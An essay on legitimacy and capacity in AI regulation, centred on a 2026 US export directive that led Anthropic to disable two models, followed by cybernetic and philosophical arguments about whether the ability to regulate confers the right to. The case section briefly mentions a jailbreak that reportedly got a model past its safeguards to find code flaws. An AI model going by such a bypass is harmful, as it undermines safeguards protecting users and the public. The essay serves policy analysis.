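# Capacity and legitimacy in AI regulation: capture, challenge and independent review of the regulators

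## Who can control advanced AI, and by what right

Governments that regulate advanced AI try to oversee the companies that build the most capable models, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some oversight bodies can only test a model, while others can fine its developer or keep the model off the market. Critics make two complaints about these bodies. The first is that an agency lacks the staff, knowledge or tools to control anything. The second is that an agency has ample tools but no good claim to use them, or uses them without giving anyone a way to object. Both complaints arose in June 2026, when the US government used export law to restrict two commercial models and the developer switched them off worldwide.

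### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a much smaller group. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and The Straits Times published Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving access to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

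He did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The company reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) independently recorded the end of access. In a blog post also titled *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, he published the log of a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. Fable 5 replied just before 9:58 pm and returned an error at 9:59. If the company's time of receipt is right, that was about four hours and forty minutes after the letter arrived.

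Lutnick's letter did not explain why he thought the restrictions were necessary, and at first the public had only Anthropic's account. According to the company, officials had offered verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them, and that nobody had shown it a harmful result.

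All of that is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a product with hundreds of millions of users to defend. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, also found the defence awkward, because Anthropic had said at launch that its new models could give real help to malicious actors, then answered the directive by calling the demonstrated capability commonplace. The two positions are compatible if the jailbreak opened up only a trivial part of what the model can do, but outsiders could not check whether it did.

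The government's account came later and gave little detail. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm commentary, reports that a US official confirmed the directive existed, and calls it the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's position that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. The fullest statement came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. At a House budget hearing reported by S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the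 directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to another Commerce unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. S&P Global reports no findings from the center.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, when officials had first raised their concern with the developer, and who in the administration would approve restoring access. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that major policy now comes in private letters to single companies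 rather than in open rules that bind everyone equally. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, he announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. S&P Global later described the restriction as only partly reversed, but Miller (2026), in *Trump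 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that Commerce had lifted the limits on both models, and Anthropic said the same. Customers regained access to Fable 5 from 1 July. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes new guardrails that block some cybersecurity queries and pass them to an older, weaker model. This fix suggests that officials had a specific worry that engineering could address, but it does not show how serious the worry was.

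### Ability, law and right

Capacity is the practical ability to steer or stop a system: information, expertise, staff, money and effective means of intervention. The government clearly had the means to intervene. Anthropic answers to US law, could turn its models off centrally, and had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, so it could hardly ignore a threat of prosecution. One letter from Lutnick was enough, but it was imprecise. It was aimed at foreigners and affected everyone, including American organisations that used the models to find vulnerabilities in their own software. The same letter would do little against an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that such models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them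 after publication.

It is less clear whether the US government has the information and expertise it needs, and a government that can shut down a model effectively may still judge poorly when to do so. According to Anthropic, the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, officials either missed the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found soon afterwards or did not think it serious enough to stop the release.

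Legal authority is a power that valid law gives to a body, within stated limits. Lutnick cited two sources of this authority, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the act, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for a specific transaction when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence uses or users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, goes confidentially to one company and takes effect without a public rule.

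Export controls may not cover access to Fable 5, because a user only sends text over the internet and gets text back, while the model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, stay on the server. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told industry that remote access to cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code changes hands. A bill now before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which Mayer Brown reads as a sign that legislators think it lacks that power today. To control access by foreigners inside the United States, the department needs a "deemed export", the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, considers the government's best counterargument, which is that access can gradually become possession through distillation, where a rival asks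 a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own on the answers. The essay responds that the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can, with labour, reconstruct source code from it. By analogy, it is hard to see why slow extraction from a chatbot should count as a deemed export.

The geographic scope is also a problem, because Section 744.22 concerns a defined set of countries and Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that fear of foreign military-intelligence services had a factual basis in the public record, given what the models can reportedly do, but finds the worldwide reach unprecedented.

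On procedure, the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps in section 4817(b)(2)(B) of the statute. Kessler told the July hearing that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process that licence applications do, but that describes how BIS works under its regulations and does not answer the question about the statute. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order (Federal Register, 2026) that favoured working "collaboratively with the private sector", and Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* quotes a clause in it disclaiming "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause does not by itself make the directive unlawful, because an order that creates no licensing power does not take away one that Congress granted.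 But it gave developers good reason to expect a voluntary scheme, and ten days later one of them learned that it needed a licence. The Harvard essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", which seems fair, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court on that point while the controls were still in force.

Legitimacy is the rightfulness of a body's claim to make binding decisions for others, so calling a regulator legitimate is a normative judgment that its claim is a good one. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among those affected that a body's power is rightful, which researchers can measure with surveys and experiments. If a poll in June had found most Americans content with the directive, it would have shown perceived legitimacy without settling whether Lutnick was entitled to act as he did.

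There is a respectable case that Lutnick was entitled to act as he did. If the jailbreak was dangerous, anyone who knew it could have kept using it during any delay, and a full public explanation might have taught it to more people. Consultation on a general rule takes months. Lutnick was appointed by an elected president and confirmed by the Senate, used an existing type of order, and withdrew it within three weeks.

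The way the government imposed the restriction is harder to defend. Anthropic says it received no written account of the evidence, and the government had published no standard for what a model must do to avoid such a restriction or have it lifted. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has a commercial interest in that position, but Meeks, who has no model to sell, made much the same complaint. Some observers also suspected retaliation, because a federal judge had already found that the government's measures in an earlier dispute over military use of Claude appeared designed to punish the company. That finding is not evidence about the June decision, but it shows why the government might have avoided some suspicion by giving reasons. Customers outside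 the United States also lost access to the models because of a decision by a government they cannot vote for.

The three answers can differ. A court could strike down the directive even if the danger was real, or uphold it even if the process was unfair. The speed of the shutdown is the best evidence of capacity in the affair, but it has no bearing on either.

### The bodies that oversee advanced AI in late 2026

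The table includes BIS alongside the specialist bodies because the June directive came from this export bureau, not from a government agency set up to deal with AI. The testing centre Kessler referred to is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Body | Legal basis | What it can compel | Staff or budget | Answers to |
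|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The EU's AI Act (2024) | Information, access for evaluation, changes to a model, its restriction or recall; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 125 staff in 2025 | The European Commission; EU courts on review |
| BIS (US) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Licences for exports, on pain of civil and criminal penalties | $122 million for enforcement; $301 million requested | Commerce Secretary; Congress |
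| CAISSI (US) | Commerce Department decision; a role in the voluntary testing framework | Nothing: developers submit models by agreement | $10 million a year | Commerce Secretary; informally the White House |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Presidential decision, October 2026 | No power announced | No details in the first announcements | The President and his chief of staff |
| UK AISI | No statute of its own; part of a government department | Nothing: developers give access by agreement | About eight times CAISSI's budget | The technology secretary, and through that minister Parliament |
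| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | Published safety frameworks and incident reports; penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Existing state offices | Governor, attorney general, state courts |
| New York | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety disclosures and incident reports; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Governor, attorney general, state courts |

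Only the EU AI Office and BIS can keep a model from users, and they hold that power on very different terms. The AI Office acts under a law that legislators wrote for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model, then request measures from the provider, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect only on 2 August 2026, so they have little track record. BIS acts under a law about goods and know-how crossing borders, and in June it acted within an afternoon.

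California and New York can fine developers, mostly for failing to publish or report what the law requires, but neither has a general power to forbid a release. Illinois has its own rules for frontier developers.

CAISSI and UK AISI can only test models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, puts CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It also reports that the centre has lacked a permanent director since July and has stopped publishing its research. According to Kessler, this unit does the government's risk assessments. In Washington, then, the people who test models and the people who can restrict them work in separate parts of one department, and the testers have less than a tenth of what BIS gets for enforcement alone.

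Voluntary testing in the United States is also less voluntary than it looks on paper. The testing body cannot compel developers, but it gains a good deal of influence because a neighbouring office can shut a product down. Under the framework that Trump ordered on 2 June, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler came close to a warning, replying, according to S&P Global, that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread and that developers who ignore the framework now know this. OpenAI had already limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, though it called the arrangement a short-term step.

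On 4 October Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) observed the next day that he had not said what powers it would have. ("Super intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI since an executive order of 29 September, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).) The Force coordinates federal agencies, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the government does not present it as a conventional regulator. It has 120 days to report on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible drawbacks of too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds, from press accounts of the charter, that the Force will consider whether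 the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. Its reported aims include preventing regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the regulation meant to restrain it, according to Mia Armitage's Hindi-language *What is Donald Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress had not authorised the plan. Her objection carries limited weight for now, because a group that only advises needs less authority than one that gives orders, but it would matter a great deal if the Force began to decide which models may go on sale.

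Companies' own promises fill part of the gap. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it "morally binding". It has no legal force, so a signatory that ignores it commits no offence and owes no fine. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Nearly six weeks later, the Associated Press found that the administration had still not said how it would monitor whether the companies were keeping their promises.

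## Why the ability to regulate does not give the right to regulate

More money, more engineers and a quicker way to stop a model would help any of the bodies in the table above control AI developers, but would not give that body more right to do so. The argument for this has three premises.

1. Capacity is the ability to bring a system to a target, and the same capacity can serve different targets.
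2. Choosing the target and binding other people to it takes a right that holds against those people.
3. Being better than others at choosing the target, or at reaching it, does not supply that right.

Mathematics can settle most of the first premise. The other two belong to political philosophy, and some prominent philosophers reject the third.

### One capacity, opposite targets

In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, a regulator is anything that keeps some quantity within limits despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or an automatic pilot. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found the field, set out its best-known result, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

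Ashby presented the law as a game played on a table. The disturbance picks a row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where the two cross is the outcome. He added one condition: no outcome appears twice in the same column, so any single response leaves different disturbances with different outcomes. If the table has *r* rows and *c* columns, the regulator cannot then get the number of distinct outcomes below *r*/*c*. Measured in logarithms, the rule is a subtraction:

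variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Eight equally likely disturbances have 3 bits of variety, because 2³ = 8, while a regulator with two responses has 1 bit.

| Disturbance | Outcome under response X | Outcome under response Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e |
| 2 | b | f |
| 3 | c | g |
| 4 | d | h |
| 5 | e | a |
| 6 | f | b |
| 7 | g | c |
| 8 | h | d |

A regulator that always answers with X lets all eight outcomes occur, so it regulates nothing. If it answers disturbances 1 to 4 with X and 5 to 8 with Y, only outcomes a, b, c and d occur, each a quarter of the time, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. No strategy does better, because each outcome appears only once under X and once under Y. At most two disturbances can therefore lead to the same outcome, so eight disturbances produce at least four outcomes.

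Now suppose that a, b, c and d are harmless and that e, f, g and h are disasters. The regulator can swap its responses, using Y for disturbances 1 to 4 and X for the rest, and produce only disasters. It still has the same two responses and the same information, and it still leaves 2 bits of variety in the outcomes. The two strategies are equally good by the measure in Ashby's law, because the law has no term for the value of an outcome.

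Ashby acknowledged that the ability to regulate does not give the right to regulate. In his first example of regulation as a game, with three disturbances and three responses, the regulator can force any one of the outcomes a, b or c every time. He then added a separate controller, who chooses the target and whom the regulator obeys, and pointed out that a perfect regulator gives that controller complete control of the outcome. Throughout the book he assumed that "outside considerations have already determined what is to be the goal". He also applied his law to Hitler, whose power to regulate Germany he put at only one man-power. Right or wrong, that estimate measures how much a dictator can control, and it would be the same for a morally good ruler.

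A regulator also needs information about the disturbances it faces. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) showed that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. He tied this limit to Claude Shannon's theorem about how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. In the example, a regulator that cannot tell the eight disturbances apart gains nothing from its second response, because all eight outcomes stay equally likely whichever way it guesses.

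Critics think people have made too much of Ashby's law of requisite variety. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a "limited tautology" that can lead designers to overlook good options. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online article, gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment with only two actions, moving at random more or moving at random less. Ashby had conceded much of this. He said the law describes arrangements in a rectangular table and does not depend on experiment, and he worked out what happens when outcomes repeat within a column. If each outcome appears up to twice in a column, two responses can reduce eight disturbances to two outcomes instead of four.

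Switching off an AI model is the extreme case of repetition, because the same response stops the model whatever the fault was. An office with few specialists can therefore stop a model it does not understand. Regulating a model that stays in use is much harder, because officials have to tell faults apart and have a suitable response to each kind. Shutdowns also have the same outcome only if one ignores the effects on the hospitals or security teams that relied on the model, since those effects vary from case to case.

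### What a "good" regulator is good at

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system with states *S*, a regulator with responses *R*, and a rule that assigns an outcome in a set *Z* to each pair of state and response. They counted regulation as successful when it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), so that the outcomes vary as little as possible. They proved that the simplest regulator to reach this minimum follows a mapping *h* from *S* to *R*, which means that each state of the system determines one response.

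The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a regulator achieves the minimum entropy of outcomes but, in some state, sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to *z*₂. Shifting a little probability towards whichever of those outcomes is already more common would make the distribution more lopsided and lower its entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the entropy was minimal. So all the responses that an optimal regulator makes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Keeping just one of those responses for each state gives the mapping *h*.

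Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem proves less than the title of their paper claims. They themselves noted that some equally successful regulators are not models of their systems and are merely more complicated than necessary. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, object that the theorem therefore establishes nothing about *every* good regulator. Control theory has a stricter related result, the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of signals must, under certain hypotheses, contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both results define "internal model" so loosely that the term fits systems without one.

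The theorem's definition of success is what matters for the question of right. Conant and Ashby began with a set of good events, such as a hunter's shot hitting a passing pheasant. They then switched to measuring success by entropy, which does not depend on which events are good, so a hunter who always misses has the same entropy of zero as one who always hits. *Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a blog post that restates the proof, remarks that it does not matter which final state the regulator reaches as long as it is always the same one. A reader commenting on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, an Alignment Forum essay, treats this as a serious defect.

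Virgo and colleagues reintroduce the good set. They call an agent a good regulator if some non-empty set of joint states of agent and environment lies inside the good set and, once entered, is never left. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C qualifies. In their account, an observer imposes the good set, which is not a physical property of the thermostat or the room. Another observer could impose a different one on the same system.

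Mick Ashby, in *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, tried to add the missing ethics to the theory. He starts from the ambiguity in "good" and claims that nine things are necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be both effective and ethical: truth, variety, predictability, purpose, ethics, intelligence, influence, integrity and transparency. Purpose is a ranked list of goals, and ethics is a ranked list of values, which always override the goals. He roughly measures effectiveness as the product of truth, variety, predictability, intelligence and influence. He subtracts from variety every option that ethics rules out, so by his formula an unscrupulous regulator has more capacity than an otherwise identical scrupulous one.

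The values still come from outside. Mick Ashby treats them as a plug-in "schema" that can encode any ethics, good or bad, and he accepts that his theorem cannot certify a schema as ethical. He suggests that a self-driving car might put a person's safety above a cow's in Europe and do the reverse in India. He proposes basing each schema on the law of a jurisdiction and having a central authority, run by humans, issue it. That is sensible for cars at a border, but it lets the people who run the authority choose the target, and the nine requirements give no reason why anyone should accept their choice.

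### Choosing for other people

An AI regulator has to decide how much risk of a serious cyberattack the public should accept in exchange for a useful product, who bears the loss when officials hold a model back, and how sure officials must be before they act. Engineers can estimate the size of a risk, but they cannot measure how much of it other people ought to accept.

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, defines authority as the power to impose duties on others at will. If an agency with authority tells a developer to run a test, the developer must run it because the agency said so, and in at least some cases must even if the agency was mistaken. Viehoff distinguishes this from two other reasons for doing what the law says. The developer may already have had the duty, as everyone has a duty not to help murderers, or it may fear the penalty. If fear were the only reason, the state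 would be in the same position as a robber demanding a wallet.

Philip Pettit gives the best-known account of what is wrong with power that lacks proper backing. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one person dominates another to the extent that he has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master may go years without interference, but he still lives at the master's mercy and has to keep him happy. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that a state avoids dominating its citizens if they share equally in controlling what it does, so that those who lose a particular decision can put it down to bad luck and need not suspect a hostile will.

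If Pettit is right, a regulator's need for a right to regulate becomes more urgent as its capacity grows. An agency that can stop any model overnight has power over every developer, and over everyone who depends on a developer's product, even in a year when it stops nothing, and developers will try to please it. Some critics find Pettit's standard too strict, since a power that nobody is at all likely to use may do people little harm. His account supports having a regulator and controlling it, rather than leaving companies alone, because a developer free to release whatever it likes may have the same sort of unchecked power over the public.

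A serious objection is that nobody needs a special right to stop a dangerous developer. If a man is about to tip poison into a reservoir, any passer-by may stop him without holding public office. John Locke thought that in a world without government everyone would be entitled to restrain wrongdoers. On this view, an official who knows that a model will help someone build a biological weapon needs no mandate to block its release.

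The objection is right that the passer-by may stop the man from poisoning the reservoir, but the passer-by is only enforcing a duty the man already had. Regulators mostly create new duties. Before an agency wrote the rule, no developer had a duty to report an incident within a fixed number of days, to use a particular test, or to apply for a licence above a particular amount of computing power. Everyone also has permission to prevent harm, so that permission cannot explain why one agency's decision should prevail over a rival agency's or the developer's own. With most AI models, people disagree about whether the model is dangerous at all and how much risk its benefits justify. If everyone could act on their own estimate, competitors could shut down one another's products in good conscience. The objection therefore justifies rescue in clear cases of grave danger, but ordinary regulation still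 requires a right to regulate.

### Does knowing better supply the right?

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever understands a subject best should therefore have the right to decide. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor usually knows more than her patient about his illness, but according to Estlund, her right to operate comes mainly from his consent. Few people have consented to their government in that way, so political authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise can provide one.

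Estlund argues that knowing better than others does not give someone the right to rule them, because a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. This excludes the mad and the vicious but includes many people who are simply mistaken. On this view, even if Catholicism were true and its priests knew God's will, a government could not properly coerce unbelievers on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Claims to expertise face the same difficulty, because reasonable people can doubt who the experts are. Estlund still thinks knowledge matters, since if fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election. He thinks democratic decisions bind people because they come from a procedure that makes better decisions than chance would, and the best decisions of any procedure that all qualified points of view can accept.

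The economist Bryan Caplan, who had proposed more power for economists, disputed this with Estlund in the online journal Cato Unbound in 2006. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, Estlund argued that economists would not be entitled to extra votes even if they did know best. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's acceptability test comes close to assuming the democracy it is meant to defend. This is a fair objection to bare majority rule. Estlund stressed in *On Bosses* that his question was not rhetorical and that some bosses can answer it.

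The acceptability test has other critics. Viehoff reports doubts about whether anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and disqualified views, and *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), in the journal *Res Publica*, also criticizes the test. But the charge of fallacy does not depend on the test. "She knows best" and "she may command" are different claims. Anyone who infers the second from the first needs a principle that connects them, and Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson each offer one.

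In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz proposed the normal justification thesis. It says that the normal way to establish one person's authority over another is to show that the second is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to him independently of the directives by accepting the first person's directives as authoritatively binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Two related theses hold that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them, and that they should replace some of those reasons in people's thinking rather than be added to them. Raz later added the condition that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself.

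Viehoff illustrates authority as a service with the case of a plane passenger who has a heart attack. A doctor on board cannot perform the resuscitation himself, so he tells another passenger what to do. The second passenger has a duty to help and will do it better by obeying, and so ought to obey. Similarly, a small AI developer with no biologists on its staff would do better to follow a competent agency's procedure for testing whether its model gives dangerous help with pathogens. On Raz's thesis, the agency then has authority over the company in that matter.

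Under Raz's thesis, a government can have authority over some people and some matters but not others. Raz accepted that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to a government's authority over the safety of drugs. A large AI developer could claim the same exemption on the ground that it knows its models better than any official does. One can answer that a company with a product to sell judges its own risks badly, and that common rules work only if everybody follows them. Those are good answers, but they make the agency's authority depend on a comparison with the company's own judgment, which the best-informed companies will dispute, sometimes perhaps successfully.

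Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's thesis mistakes a reason for taking orders for a right to give them. An investor might do much better by treating a financial adviser's instructions as final. If she ignores them she is foolish, but she has not wronged the adviser, who has no standing to demand obedience or hold her to account. For Darwall, authority consists in that standing, and the benefit of obeying does not create it. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (2003) that Raz considers how well people would do by following a government's directives but leaves out how the government reaches them. Hershovitz does not think excellent guidance would make a regime legitimate if it refused its subjects any part in its decisions. In later work he ties authority to roles, such as parent or judge, within practices that themselves need a moral justification.

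Viehoff criticises Raz's approach on its own terms. Obeying an expert is supposed to make up for a person's own unreliability, so it helps only if that person can identify the expert reliably enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer judges its duties correctly 70% of the time on its own, a real expert 90%, and a plausible fraud 40%. Following a supposed expert then improves the developer's accuracy only if it picks the real one more than 60% of the time. For an expert to rule a whole society, most people must also settle on the same one.

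Non-experts can often tell who is reliable on technical questions. People who know nothing about making shoes can tell whether a pair fits. But they can judge someone's moral record only against their own considered moral views, and their moral judgment is what is in doubt. People with different values will therefore pick different moral experts, and no single expert will have authority over them all. This is the most useful reply to Raz for AI regulation because it separates the technical parts of a regulator's work from the moral ones. Outsiders can check whether a testing agency predicted a model's abilities correctly, but they have no comparable way to check whether it put the right value on a small chance of catastrophe.

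In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), Arneson argues that a person has a moral right to exercise political power just to the extent that granting it produces the best consequences overall. On his view, nobody has a basic right to vote either, because a vote is a small share of power over other people. Good consequences include the protection of people's moral rights, so an agency that prevented cyberattacks but imprisoned its critics would not pass the test.

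Darwall's reply also works here, because good consequences are a reason to want people to obey but do not by themselves give a particular official the standing to demand obedience. Hershovitz's point about procedures is easier to resist, since Arneson can say that procedures matter only when they improve results. The two sides are then left disagreeing about whether ruling people without giving them a say is wrong in itself.

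A. John Simmons's distinction in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999) accommodates much of what Arneson values. Simmons separates showing that a kind of state is good to have from showing that a particular state has the right to impose duties on particular people. The first depends on the state's virtues, and the second on its dealings with those people, which for Simmons means chiefly their consent. A business can be efficient, honest and useful to its town, but that does not make a passer-by its customer or oblige him to pay its bills. Similarly, even an overwhelming case for having an AI regulator leaves open whether a particular regulator has the right to command a particular developer.

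Simmons accepts that hardly any existing state meets his standard, which requires consent. Few people who design regulators will agree with him. But his distinction does not depend on requiring consent, and someone who thinks that fair democratic procedure can create the right to regulate can make the same distinction.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a group of AI safety engineers takes over a national licensing agency by force and locks out its lawful head. Under the engineers, the agency blocks more dangerous models and approves harmless ones faster. Under Raz's thesis, they have authority over any developer who does better by following them. Seizing the agency may strengthen their claim, because everybody now looks to it for common rules. Arneson must also accept their authority if the results are the best available, though he can count against them the danger that other armed groups will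 copy them.

Developers have a duty to act on some of the engineers' announcements but not others. If the engineers announce that a model gives real help with nerve agents, its developer should keep it off the market, because the developer has a duty not to assist mass murder and now has good evidence that releasing the model would do so. If they announce a new licence fee or a quota on releases, the developer may comply from fear or to prevent chaos, but it has no duty to them to do so. A lawful successor with the same competence could adopt the same fee and create a duty to pay it, so competence cannot explain the difference.

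A commissioner could be chosen in a fair election, under a statute that lets her license advanced models, but have only five lawyers, no laboratory and no power to make developers show her anything. Her authority would be legitimate because voters gave it to her, but she would have no way to tell safe models from dangerous ones. In terms of Ashby's table, she could choose between two responses, declaring a model safe or dangerous, but could not see which row, or disturbance, she was responding to.

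Estlund's theory counts against the commissioner's authority to make safety rulings. He compares democratic authority with a jury's. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials tend to convict the guilty and spare the innocent. If juries decided at random, he says, it would be hard to see why anybody should heed them. The commissioner's safety rulings are like the verdicts of such juries. The objection is weaker against her other powers. She can still set the level of risk that the public will tolerate, hire people who know how to measure it, and require developers to disclose tests.

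She could also wait for accidents and learn from them. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it inferior to acting on causes. In their example, a cow has a reflex that makes heat once its blood has cooled, but it normally responds earlier, when its skin senses cold air. An agency that relies on incident reports can respond only after something has gone wrong. It can improve over time where the early errors are small, but would be of little use against a danger whose first instance is a catastrophe.

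An official with no clear statutory power orders a developer to switch off a model after credible evidence that it is helping attackers break into hospital systems. The argument from the reservoir justifies her order for a day, because the harm is grave and close, there is no time to consult anyone, and the developer can turn the model back on tomorrow. She needs good evidence about this danger and no gentler way to stop it, but she does not need to be the best judge of AI risk in general.

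After a year, the same order has become a policy. Customers have moved elsewhere, rivals have taken the market, and staff have left. There has been time to publish the evidence, hear the developer, test repairs and ask a legislature for a rule, so lack of time no longer excuses her. The danger may still be real, in which case the model should perhaps stay off. But reasonable people can now disagree about whether it is still real and whether it justifies the growing losses, and she cannot settle those questions for everyone by citing an emergency that ended eleven months ago. The June 2026 directive, whose controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, falls somewhere between an emergency order and a policy. There is no exact point at which one becomes the other, which is a good reason to give an emergency order an expiry date and make whoever issued it justify any renewal.

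Suppose an automated regulator reviews every proposed release and is correct 99 times in 100. If "correct" means that it accurately predicts whether a model can perform some dangerous task, outsiders can check its record, and Raz's argument is at its strongest. A developer whose own forecasts are right 80 times in 100 would be unreasonable to prefer them to the regulator's. But the regulator still gets 100 decisions wrong in every 10,000, and the companies harmed by those errors need somebody with the power to correct them.

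If "correct" means that the program blocks the releases that *ought* to be blocked, someone must first have told it how to weigh safety against usefulness, privacy and price. That person is Ashby's separate controller, who sets the regulator's target. The better the regulator, the more completely the controller determines the result, so near-perfect automation would increase the power of whoever writes the standard. It would also give them less to learn from. Ashby proved that a regulator guided only by its errors cannot be perfect, because the more it succeeds, the less information it receives. People who supervise a program by watching for visible mistakes have the same problem.

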